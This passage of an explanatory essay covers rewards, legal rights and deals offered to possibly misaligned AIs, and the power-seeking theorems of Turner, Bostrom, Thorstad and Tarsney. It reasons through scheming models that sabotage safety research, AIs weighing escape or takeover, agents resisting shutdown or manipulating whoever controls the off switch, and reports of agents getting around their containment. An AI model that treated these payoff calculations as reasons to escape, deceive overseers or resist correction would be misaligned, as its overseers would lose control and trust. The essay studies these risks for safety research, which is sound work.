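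Carlsmith lists five difficulties, the most basic being that an AI may be so powerful that it doesn't need a reward. With $S = 1$, $F = 0$ and a 95% chance of success, cooperating has to be worth at least 0.95 to the AI. An AI that could take control could usually also take whatever people were offering. So he expects rewards to work best on weaker AIs, though he thinks they could still influence a stronger one if its rogue options are limited or its aims are only partly bad.

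People also have to find something the AI wants, which is hard if they don't know its objective. They can offer things that are useful for almost any objective, such as computing power or a say in what happens to its future copies. They can also save a copy of the AI and promise to reward it once they have better tools for identifying its motives. How an AI responds to an offer can also reveal its motives. For example, if an AI has always claimed that it only wants to help users, but it accepts free computing time and uses it for something bizarre, its developers learn that the claim was false.

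The reward then has to improve the cooperative option more than the rogue one. Suppose developers give the AI in the table its own computers, and this raises $C$ from 0.30 to 0.35. If the AI can also use the computers to prepare an escape that succeeds 40% of the time, giving it the computers makes it go rogue. Rewards can therefore backfire in the same way as restrictions. Carlsmith suggests rewarding only cooperation that people can verify, such as a report of sabotage backed by checkable evidence. Even legal protections for all AIs could help, because an AI would lose them by overthrowing the legal order.

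The AI also has to believe the offer. A developer can easily keep a promise about how it will treat an AI next week, but has much less control over what happens in twenty years. Even a sincere developer has to persuade an AI that has seen many fake offers in tests.

The last difficulty is how much the AI would have to be offered. Suppose an AI with $p = 0.20$ and $F = 0$ values a share $x$ of the world's resources at exactly $x$. It would want a 20% share to cooperate. If it valued that share at $\sqrt{x}$, so that each addition mattered less than the one before, 4% would be enough. If the AI thought it had only a 50% chance of receiving what it was promised, these shares would rise to 40% and 16%. For an AI with a 1% chance of success and no doubts about the promise, they would be 1% and 0.01%. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about AIs that want things soon and in limited amounts. He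 warns that other AIs planning a takeover might also make offers for the AI's help.

### Contract and property rights

A developer can improve an AI's options within its own laboratory, but the AI's prospects also depend on the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that human-level AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

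Under current law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so if the AI's aims differ even moderately from its own, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. In Carlsmith's terms, such an AI expects about as little from cooperating as from a failed rebellion, so even a small chance of success can make rebellion worthwhile. Threatening to punish the AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

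Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

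This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a designer could remove the option to defect for both players, but here no one has the power to remove the option to attack for both sides.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained against their will is an obvious remedy, but a fragile one. It can work with the payoffs above. If humans make the AIs work for human ends but treat them a little better, the AIs get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500, and neither side gains by changing its own choice. But if a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to hand over more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs, so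 no transfer would work. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because every point it gives them comes from humans, who would gain by taking it back.

Humans and AIs could both gain from trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. A court could enforce that contract, but not a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because the winner of a war would control the courts. In the model, each completed exchange gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy it. Corporations can already make contracts, own property and sue.

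The model leaves out *discounting*, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At $\delta = 0.999$ the whole series is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. A 0.1% risk, after each exchange, that the other side attacks or the law changes would have the same effect. Frequent trade would help, since less can change between one exchange and the next. But peace in this model requires patience and confidence on both sides, however many exchanges they expect.

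Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace isn't guaranteed even with their numbers, because either side should attack first if it expects the other to attack. They would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still easy to control, so that later AIs have evidence that humans prefer to trade.

Rights also give AIs resources, which they could use to become dangerous. An AI with a modest chance of winning a war now might trade peacefully for years, grow rich and then win easily. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, barring AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Fines could also deter an AI once it has property to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special legal entities called A-corps for AI agents, adds that agents with harmful aims would want resources anyway. Without a legal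 route they would acquire them less visibly, whereas a court could confiscate an A-corp's assets. This advantage depends on somebody recognising the harmful aims in time, and an AI planning to turn on people later would have every reason to follow the rules until then.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Legal reform is slow, and some proposals would let developers make deals with AIs before it happens. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own aims but are too weak to take over. It describes a hypothetical model from 2028 that usually does its job but occasionally sabotages safety research when it thinks nobody will notice. The model never attempts a takeover, but its more capable successor carries one out, partly because people never found out what the first model was doing.

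The weaker model has poor alternatives to a deal. By this definition it has at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, and its developer will soon replace it. It could help its successor, but the successor may have different goals and no reason to help in return. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developer, which had more freedom, has already failed at a similar task.

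Redwood Research suggests that the developer donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging research, reveal security holes it has found, and demonstrate how it could deceive its overseers. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept the deal. The trustees could then spend it as the AI wished, within limits that prevent harm.

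The AI negotiates at a disadvantage because it forgets the conversation when it ends, while the developer keeps everything the AI revealed. A deal also has to influence the AI in later conversations, perhaps because the developer trains it on documents that describe the agreement. And an AI with nothing to hide might accept a deal just because agreeing seemed helpful. Redwood Research would therefore probably pay only AIs that were actually scheming and able to help. That saves money, but it gives a well-behaved AI a reason to pretend to be scheming, so the developer would need evidence that is hard to fake.

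Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes deals for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. The AI would be safe and useful during that time, and people would pay it later if they could confirm that it had complied and would spend the money acceptably. Nardo separates whether people can make believable promises from whether an AI that believed them would behave better. The AI has to trust the courts under Salib and Goldstein's plan and the trustees under Redwood Research's. Nardo's scheme, which grew out of a discussion with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, depends more on particular people keeping their word.

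Trust is hard to establish because safety researchers have good reasons to lie to AIs. They stage fake escape opportunities to see whether a model takes them, and they have made false offers of payment. A model with this information may treat a real offer as another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explore rules that would let companies make believable promises. The second also aims to keep those rules compatible with useful tests. Carlsmith suggests a special channel that the company never uses for anything false.

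Confinement makes this problem worse because a laboratory that controls everything an AI reads can fake an email, a contract or a news report about the foundation. It would have much more trouble faking the whole internet for an agent that browses freely. The more tightly an AI is confined, the less reason it has to believe any offer, so a developer who wants to rely on both confinement and deals has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

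### AIs that don't need a deal

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to defeat humanity with almost no losses would gain nothing from their scheme. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do this, partly because war destroys things both sides want. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they would expect 72% and humans 8%. Some peaceful divisions would still be better for both, but humans could count on little more than 8% and could get at most 28%.

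Their other reason is comparative advantage, the principle that people can profitably trade with someone who is better than they are at everything. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers more efficiently than people could, but controlling the robots would take computing time away from finding primes. It might do better to hire people and pay them with, say, the formula for a vaccine. The argument fails if the AI's scarcest resource is something people also need to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would gain by taking humanity's supply and letting people starve.

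*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds that useful work doesn't guarantee good pay. An AI pays suppliers the full value of their cooperation only if it can't get the same cooperation elsewhere. If millions of people can look after computers, each is easy to replace, and the AI can pay them little even if it couldn't manage with none of them. People would then have to rely more on AIs caring about them than on trade.

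That care may not last when AIs compete with each other. Suppose AIs that care about people leave them 10% of their resources, while misaligned AIs keep everything. The misaligned AIs will spread unless they expect to lose at least 10% to penalties. If monitors detect half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 40% of the resources of those they detect, the expected loss is 20%, and misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors are AIs, detection gets worse as more of them are misaligned. With a misaligned share $z$, the expected loss in this example is $0.2(1-z)$. Once more than half of the AIs are misaligned, the expected loss falls below 10% and misaligned AIs take over. Rewards and rights would therefore have to take effect early, while people or trustworthy AIs still did most of the monitoring.

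Another objection to legal standing for AIs is that it could obscure the responsibility of the people who build and run them. A company whose AI had caused harm could tell the victims to sue the AI, which might own very little. In reply to a related worry, Salib and Goldstein argue that laws aimed only at people will fail once AIs operate without human oversight, so the law needs some way to act on AIs directly. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by keeping developers liable as well, but companies would have a motive to lobby against that.

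The objection is weaker against improvements that don't require legal standing. A foundation with human trustees can hold money for an AI without the AI becoming a legal person. When a coding agent hands back an impossible task, a person becomes responsible for deciding what to do next.

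## Whether a restricted agent has reason to regain its options

Critics of confinement and supporters of better permitted options both assume that a restricted AI would gain something by getting its lost actions back. The inequality for a lone agent partly supports this, since an extra option never lowers the agent's score if it chooses well. But the inequality doesn't show how often an extra option would raise the score, or by how much. An agent that has no use for a locked folder has no reason to break into it, and one that would gain only a little may leave it alone if the drawbacks of breaking in outweigh the gain.

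The question matters mainly once an agent is running. By then its principal has already decided to switch it on, so the agent no longer benefits from the restriction as it did in the deployment game.

### From chess robots to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that agents with very different goals would resist restriction. He argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers take care to prevent it. His example was a robot programmed only with the goal of playing chess. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because more computers would let it play more or better chess.

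Omohundro also considered how developers might try to prevent an AI from modifying itself by denying it access to its own code. If modifying itself would serve its goals, he said, it would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". Giving it an aversion to changing its code wouldn't help either, because it could build a second program to do the computing for it. Omohundro also said that the AI would devote all its efforts to getting around the barrier, but that doesn't follow from his premises. A chess robot that spent all its time on a barrier would play no chess, so it should put in only as much effort as getting past the barrier is worth.

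The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into the general thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five intermediate goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue, almost whatever their final goals were: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. A restriction can obstruct any of these. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, so a limit on its computing power means it calculates fewer.

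Bostrom attached conditions to most of the instrumental goals on his list. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and an agent may do better without extra resources if they are hard to acquire. Agents may be unable to expand if competitors have already taken the available resources. Bostrom also allowed that an agent might change its final goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, which is a form of commitment.

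Whether a restricted agent tries to regain its options depends on how much it would gain, because even a small penalty for using resources can outweigh a small gain. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but if using resources carries no penalty and the AI has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. A small penalty would end the checking quickly.

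### Measuring power

A group of researchers led by Alexander Turner gave the thesis a mathematical form. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model the world as a *Markov decision process*. This is a set of states that an agent moves between by taking actions, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve goals from where it is:

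$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, so a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. $V^*(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many possible reward functions, since the definition is meant for an agent whose goal nobody knows. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step, because the discounts on all future steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

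Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Locking it into one of the two therefore lowers its average reward by 1/6.

How much a restriction harms an agent also depends on the agent's patience. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online explanation of the theory, Turner describes an agent that can take some candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. An agent that cares only about the next step compares candy with waiting and gets the better of two random values, which averages 2/3. A very patient agent compares the three final outcomes and averages 3/4. Two of those three outcomes require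 waiting, so waiting is best for two-thirds of patient agents but only half of impatient ones. A restriction that removes future choices would therefore matter more to patient agents.

Whether the restriction is permanent also makes a large difference. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always move between two states in either direction in one step, the power of those states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. So a patient agent loses almost no power when it loses a permission that it can get back whenever it asks. It can lose far more if the permission is never restored.

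### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues' main results concern which actions are best for most goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between two rooms, with no way back. The first room offers only outcome A, and the second offers a choice of B or C. If the agent's goal ranks the three outcomes without ties, there are six possible orders. A comes first in two of them, and the second room is best in the other four.

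The general proof pairs up goals in the same way. If one set of outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, swapping the values of matching outcomes turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So whatever values a goal assigns, at least as many of its versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. If the larger set also has leftover outcomes that could be best for some goal, then for some goals more versions favour the larger set than the smaller. "Most goals" here means most ways of assigning the same values to different outcomes, not most of the goals that developers are likely to give an AI.

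A game of noughts and crosses illustrates the result if the agent may prefer any final board, not just a winning one. In the position that Turner describes, five moves end the game at once, while a sixth leaves five other endings available. If all ten endings are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, each of the first five moves is best for 10% of goals, and the sixth is best for 50%. Shutdown is like a move that ends the game because it leads to one state that the agent can never leave. Avoiding it is therefore better for most goals when many other final states are available.

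The inequality for a lone agent covers an agent that regains its lost actions and keeps the ones it already had. The theorem also covers a restricted agent that has to give up its permitted outcomes to escape, for example because its principal would never trust it again. Even then, escape is best for most goals if the outcomes available after escape are sufficiently numerous and varied.

The best action sometimes leads to less power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second is best for two-thirds of goals. These numbers would arise if one path led to a village where the agent could stay or travel on to either of two towns, and the other path led straight to the towns. The village offers more choices, but an agent that prefers one of the towns to the village should go there directly.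 Similarly, an agent that can already do what it wants with its current permissions gains nothing by first getting an administrator's password.

Extra options are also of little use to an agent that can't find or use them. In another example, there are five final outcomes, but reaching two of them requires finding the right action among an astronomical number. An agent that hasn't found those actions can choose among only three outcomes and averages 3/4, while one that knows how to reach all five averages 5/6. Similarly, getting an administrator's password raises the scores only of agents that can use it, so the incentive to regain options should grow as agents become more capable.

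Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely and an agent that always acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in many decision procedures that can be redirected by changing their goal, including some far from optimal. Turner has since become much more doubtful about the early work. In a note he added to his explanation in 2023, he called the work correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it treats the reward function as what a trained agent tries to maximise, when in practice rewards shape the agent during training.

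### How much a random goal would gain

The theorem counts goals but doesn't measure how much the agent gains under each one. To see the difference in a simple model, suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes and the agent's principal permits $k$ of them. The value of each outcome to the agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely.

The best of $n$ such numbers averages $n/(n+1)$. This is because $n$ random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ gaps of the same average length, and the highest point is one gap below 1. The average gain from regaining every outcome is therefore

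$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{k}{k+1} \;=\; \frac{n-k}{n} \times \frac{n}{(n+1)(k+1)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that the agent's favourite outcome is blocked. The second is the average gain when it is blocked. If $n$ is large, the second factor is close to $1/(k+1)$, so this gain depends almost entirely on how many outcomes the agent still has.

| | 3 permitted, 97 blocked | 50 permitted, 50 blocked |
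|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best outcome is blocked | 97% | 50% |
| Average value of the best permitted outcome | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Average value of the best of all 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average gain from regaining access to all | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the gain exceeds 0.05 | 83% | 4% |

With only 3 outcomes permitted, nearly every agent would rather have full access, and most would gain a lot from it. Half of all agents would still prefer full access with 50 permitted, but they would gain very little. If the effort or the risk of failure reduced the gain from escaping by 0.05, 83% of the agents with 3 outcomes would still find it worthwhile, compared with only 4% of those with 50. If escaping also meant giving up the permitted outcomes, the average gain for agents with 50 would be zero, since they would be exchanging one set of 50 for another.

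A wish to regain options can therefore be very common but too weak to affect what agents do. This supports the view that a principal should consider the options it leaves an agent as well as those it removes.

But these reassuring numbers depend on two assumptions. One is that no outcome can be worth more than 1. The best of the 50 permitted outcomes is so close to this limit that no blocked outcome can be much better. Suppose instead that values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and no upper limit. The best of 50 outcomes then averages 4.50 and the best of 100 averages 5.19, so full access adds 0.69, or about 15%, compared with only 1% before. The chance that the best outcome is blocked is still one half.

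The other assumption is that the permitted outcomes differ in ways that matter to the agent. An assistant that wants to cook, for example, would gain little from 50 slightly different ways to write a shopping list. If all 50 permitted outcomes were near-copies, they would amount to a single random draw. The agent would average 0.50 with them alone and 0.98 with the 50 blocked outcomes added, a gain of 0.48.

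### Whether real goals resemble random draws

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind prove much less than people have claimed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates several claims that often go under one name: that power helps with most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

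He raises three objections to using Turner's theorems as evidence for the last of these claims. The theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown, which he calls a shift of premise. Proof that an AI trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off would matter if such an AI existed, but it would be no reason to expect one. Power in Turner's sense is only a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent might want it in order to save whales.

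This objection leaves the narrower worry about restriction mostly intact. An agent doesn't need catastrophic ambitions to use a password that somebody left in a file, because doing so takes almost no effort. Its principal may have restricted it precisely because nobody knew whether it would use its options for good or harmful ends. But the objection does show that an agent that would prefer more permissions wouldn't necessarily do great harm to get them, as people often infer.

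In the theorems, shutdown is unattractive because it is a single state with no way out. Thorstad's second objection replaces that state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems then imply that most goals favour going in. With 95 states in Dreamland and 5 outside, a patient agent with random values would go there 95% of the time.

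Supporters of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then developers could easily remove the danger by sealing an AI inside a large enough Dreamland, where it would want to stay. Supporters could instead reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and would care about Dreamland no more than about a single shutdown state. Thorstad sympathises with that reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, the fact that shutdown is only one state also proves little.

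The second reply seems right, and it weakens the theorems more than the worry behind them. An agent's reason to regain options depends on how many outcomes differ in ways it cares about, as the example of the 50 near-copies showed. A sealed computer, however many internal states it has, offers very few such differences to an agent whose goal concerns the outside world, though it may offer plenty to one whose goal is to prove theorems. Judging how strongly an AI would want to leave a sandbox therefore requires knowing something about its goal, and not only the number of states inside and outside.

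The third objection is that the theorems describe what would happen if an agent's values were shuffled, and real agents don't get their values that way. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him prefer robbing her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training isn't random either, and Thorstad expects a capable AI with reasonably good training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

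Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some shuffled versions of a goal may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) later considered only the goals that would have produced the right behaviour during training. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports their argument that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that training leaves the agent with some goal from this set, so their result only partly closes the gap between theory and practice.

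For a principal deciding how strong a barrier to build, this is the most important objection. In the uniform model, the agent's favourite outcome is blocked 97% of the time because 97 of the 100 outcomes are blocked. But if 90% of an AI developer's training runs produced an agent whose favourite outcome was permitted, the chance of that outcome being blocked would be 10%, however many outcomes the principal blocked. The true figure depends on how well training works, so the principal can't find it by counting options.

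Thorstad is optimistic about training partly because language models understand instructions well. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a difficult task. Developers have since reported agents getting around their containment while working on ordinary tasks, so understanding what people want doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect a limit.

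Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. According to Clark, Gallow found that random desires make some choices more likely but guarantee none of them. The favoured choices include keeping one's desires unchanged and leaving oneself more choices later, but Gallow thought the agent was no more likely than not to choose survival. Thorstad adds, also from Gallow, that a tendency to keep options open doesn't imply a tendency to make them as secure as possible, and that an agent that disempowered humans might lose options because it would have fewer others to interact with.

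A restricted agent that tends to leave itself more choices has some reason to undo the restriction, but Gallow's work doesn't show that this reason is strong enough to justify much risk. He also warned against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's goals without giving anything up, then every agent benefits from it, but an agent nearly always has to give something up to regain real options.

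### Which options agents would pay to regain

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the thesis without assuming much about an agent's goal. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in an outcome. Each strategy the agent can choose gives it a *lottery*, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

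Tarsney proves that when an agent's range of lotteries gains some new ones and loses none, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the wider range, though for many goals the additions make no difference. If the range widens in every direction, so that the agent can improve on its previous best whatever it wants, almost every agent strictly prefers the wider range and would take at least a small risk to get it.

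Access to one folder usually helps with only some goals. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, though Tarsney notes that this is an idealisation. Removing a specialised permission should therefore give fewer agents a reason to resist than removing a general-purpose resource. A principal that has to restrict both should expect more resistance to the limits on money and computing power.

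Most real choices don't fit either pattern, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

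| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with everything except one disaster prefers being able to rule that disaster out, while an agent that wants only one thing prefers being able to make it more likely. Neither kind of control is greater in general, so nobody can predict which kind an agent will choose without knowing something about the agent. A restricted AI might face a similar choice if it could escape only by giving up its job and its principal's trust. It would be exchanging one kind of influence for another, and only its goal determines which is worth more to it.

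Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent could get nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no situation is better for any goal, and almost absolute power is nearly as good. If an AI has a real chance of taking control of everything, it hardly matters that smaller amounts of power are hard to compare. But if AIs live among many competing powers, much as in the present world, seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life in Tarsney's human example.

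How strongly an agent is drawn to even absolute power depends on how good its permitted outcomes are. Suppose success is worth 1 to an AI and failure 0. By the rule for partial barriers, it tries to escape only if its chance of success is higher than the value of its best permitted outcome. With 50 permitted outcomes from the uniform model, that value averages 0.98, so a typical agent would need to be almost certain of success. An agent whose best permitted outcome is worth only 0.10 would try if its chance of success were 11%.

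Regaining options also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. A principal usually restricts an agent because it fears such a conflict, so an agent that regains an option often does take some control from the principal.

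### Giving an agent no use for the blocked options

If an agent's reason to escape comes from its goal, designers could try to choose a goal that gives it no such reason. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed such a design in 2020. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards it for its answers. It works in episodes and pursues only the reward for the current episode. No information leaves the room until the episode ends, and by then the operator has settled all the rewards for that episode.

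The agent could take control of the world only by influencing something outside the room. But it can't affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then nothing can change its reward for the episode. In the uniform model, every blocked outcome is therefore worth nothing extra to the agent, so it gains nothing by escaping, however many outcomes are blocked. This result depends on both the sealed room and the short-term goal. An agent with the same goal but an internet connection could use the connection to raise its reward before the episode ended. An agent with long-term goals would still have a reason to plant ideas in the operator's mind, even in a sealed room.

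The design depends on the agent learning the right explanation for its rewards, which is that they come from what the operator does inside the room. The agent's experience could fit equally well with the rewards depending on something that happens outside after the door opens, such as what is finally written in a record of the episode. An agent that believed this second explanation would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and his co-authors therefore penalize explanations that need a lot of computer memory. They assume that an accurate explanation involving the outside world has to simulate more, and so needs more memory, than the correct one. Under that assumption, they prove that with a suitable penalty the agent eventually stops having any reason to seek power outside the room.

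Even if that assumption is true, today's training methods don't produce exactly the agent in the proof. A language model could come to care about something that lasts beyond the episode, as the counterfactual oracle could. The design also doesn't stop the agent from deceiving or frightening the operator into giving it a high reward. It suits only work that the operator can judge before leaving the room, which might include a mathematical proof but not a plan to run a business for a year.

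### Making the restriction useful to the agent

The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017, instead gives the agent a reason to leave people able to stop it. The agent wants whatever its principal wants but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the principal decide whether to switch it off.

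Suppose the cheesecake assistant is of this kind and is considering the trip to Japan. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the user would welcome the trip, which would then be worth 6, and a 30% chance that the trip would be worth −10. Buying the ticket without asking is worth

$$0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 10 = 1.2.$$

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks, and the user always decides correctly, the ticket is bought only when the user wants it, which is worth $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$. The assistant does best to ask. More generally, if $U$ is the uncertain value of the action to the principal, then

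$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed principal decide, and the right side is the most the agent can get by deciding alone. The two sides are equal if the agent already knows whether the action is good. So the agent benefits from the off switch only because the principal's decision gives it information it doesn't have.

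This depends on the principal deciding well enough. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, asking is worth $4.2 - 7.2e$, which is more than 1.2 as long as the user is wrong less than about 42% of the time. A confident agent, however, has a reason to bypass a principal who makes even rare mistakes. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user would welcome the trip. By its own estimate, buying the ticket at once is then worth 5.84 and asking is worth $5.94 - 6.04e$, so it prefers not to ask if the user is wrong more than about 1.7% of the time.

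That would be reasonable if the confidence were justified. But if the true chance is only 70% and the user is wrong 5% of the time, the overconfident assistant buys the ticket and averages 1.2, when asking would have averaged 3.84. The design therefore depends on the agent aiming at what people want, knowing how unsure it should be, and having a principal whose decisions are informative. The agent also has less reason to defer as it learns. This does little harm if it learns correctly, but people may not be able to tell whether it has.

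Clark examines the opposite case, an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. The possibility that people will intervene only lowers the value such an agent expects. If its goal is worth 10 and there is a 5% chance that people will intervene and reduce this to 0, the agent would gain 0.5 by removing that chance. It has an incentive to do so if it would lose less than 0.5 in the process, and otherwise it does not interfere with the people in charge.

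Clark argues that a goal of improving human welfare doesn't solve this problem. An AI with that goal wouldn't kill people, but it might still make sure nobody ever used the off switch. The people who control the switch are usually a tiny part of the population whose welfare the AI counts. If ten people control it and the AI adds up the welfare of eight billion, manipulating those ten barely lowers the total. Clark's argument assumes an agent with complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to Elliott Thornley's proposal to leave some of an agent's preferences incomplete.

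The off-switch game deals most directly with restrictions that let a person decide case by case. A fixed limit is a harder case because it applies even when the principal would approve of exceeding it. Suppose an assistant with a fifty-dollar cap finds ingredients for sixty dollars that the user might be willing to buy. An assistant that shares the user's goals still has a reason to want the cap raised. But if it is unsure whether the user would agree, it does better by asking for the extra ten dollars than by bypassing the cap.

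## How tightly to limit an agent whose aims are uncertain

Fifty dollars may be the wrong cap for the cheesecake assistant. A lower cap would prevent more waste, while a higher one would let the assistant buy good ingredients on days when they cost sixty. The user would have to check prices to know which is better, and the assistant was supposed to save them that work.

Economists call the question of how tightly to limit an agent the delegation problem. A principal sets the limits, and a better-informed but biased agent chooses within them. Bengt Holmström set out the theory in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). His standard model gives the exact limit to set when the principal knows the agent's bias. Later economists studied other kinds of bias, and some now ask what to do about an AI whose bias nobody knows.

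### The best cap for a known bias

Suppose a company lets an AI agent decide how much to spend on each repair to its machines. The right amount, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent can inspect the fault and find out what it is. The agent always wants to spend $b$ more than that. With amounts in thousands of dollars, $\theta$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$. If the agent spends $a$, the losses are

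$$\text{principal: } (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{agent: } (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

Because of the squares, missing by $200 is four times as bad as missing by $100.

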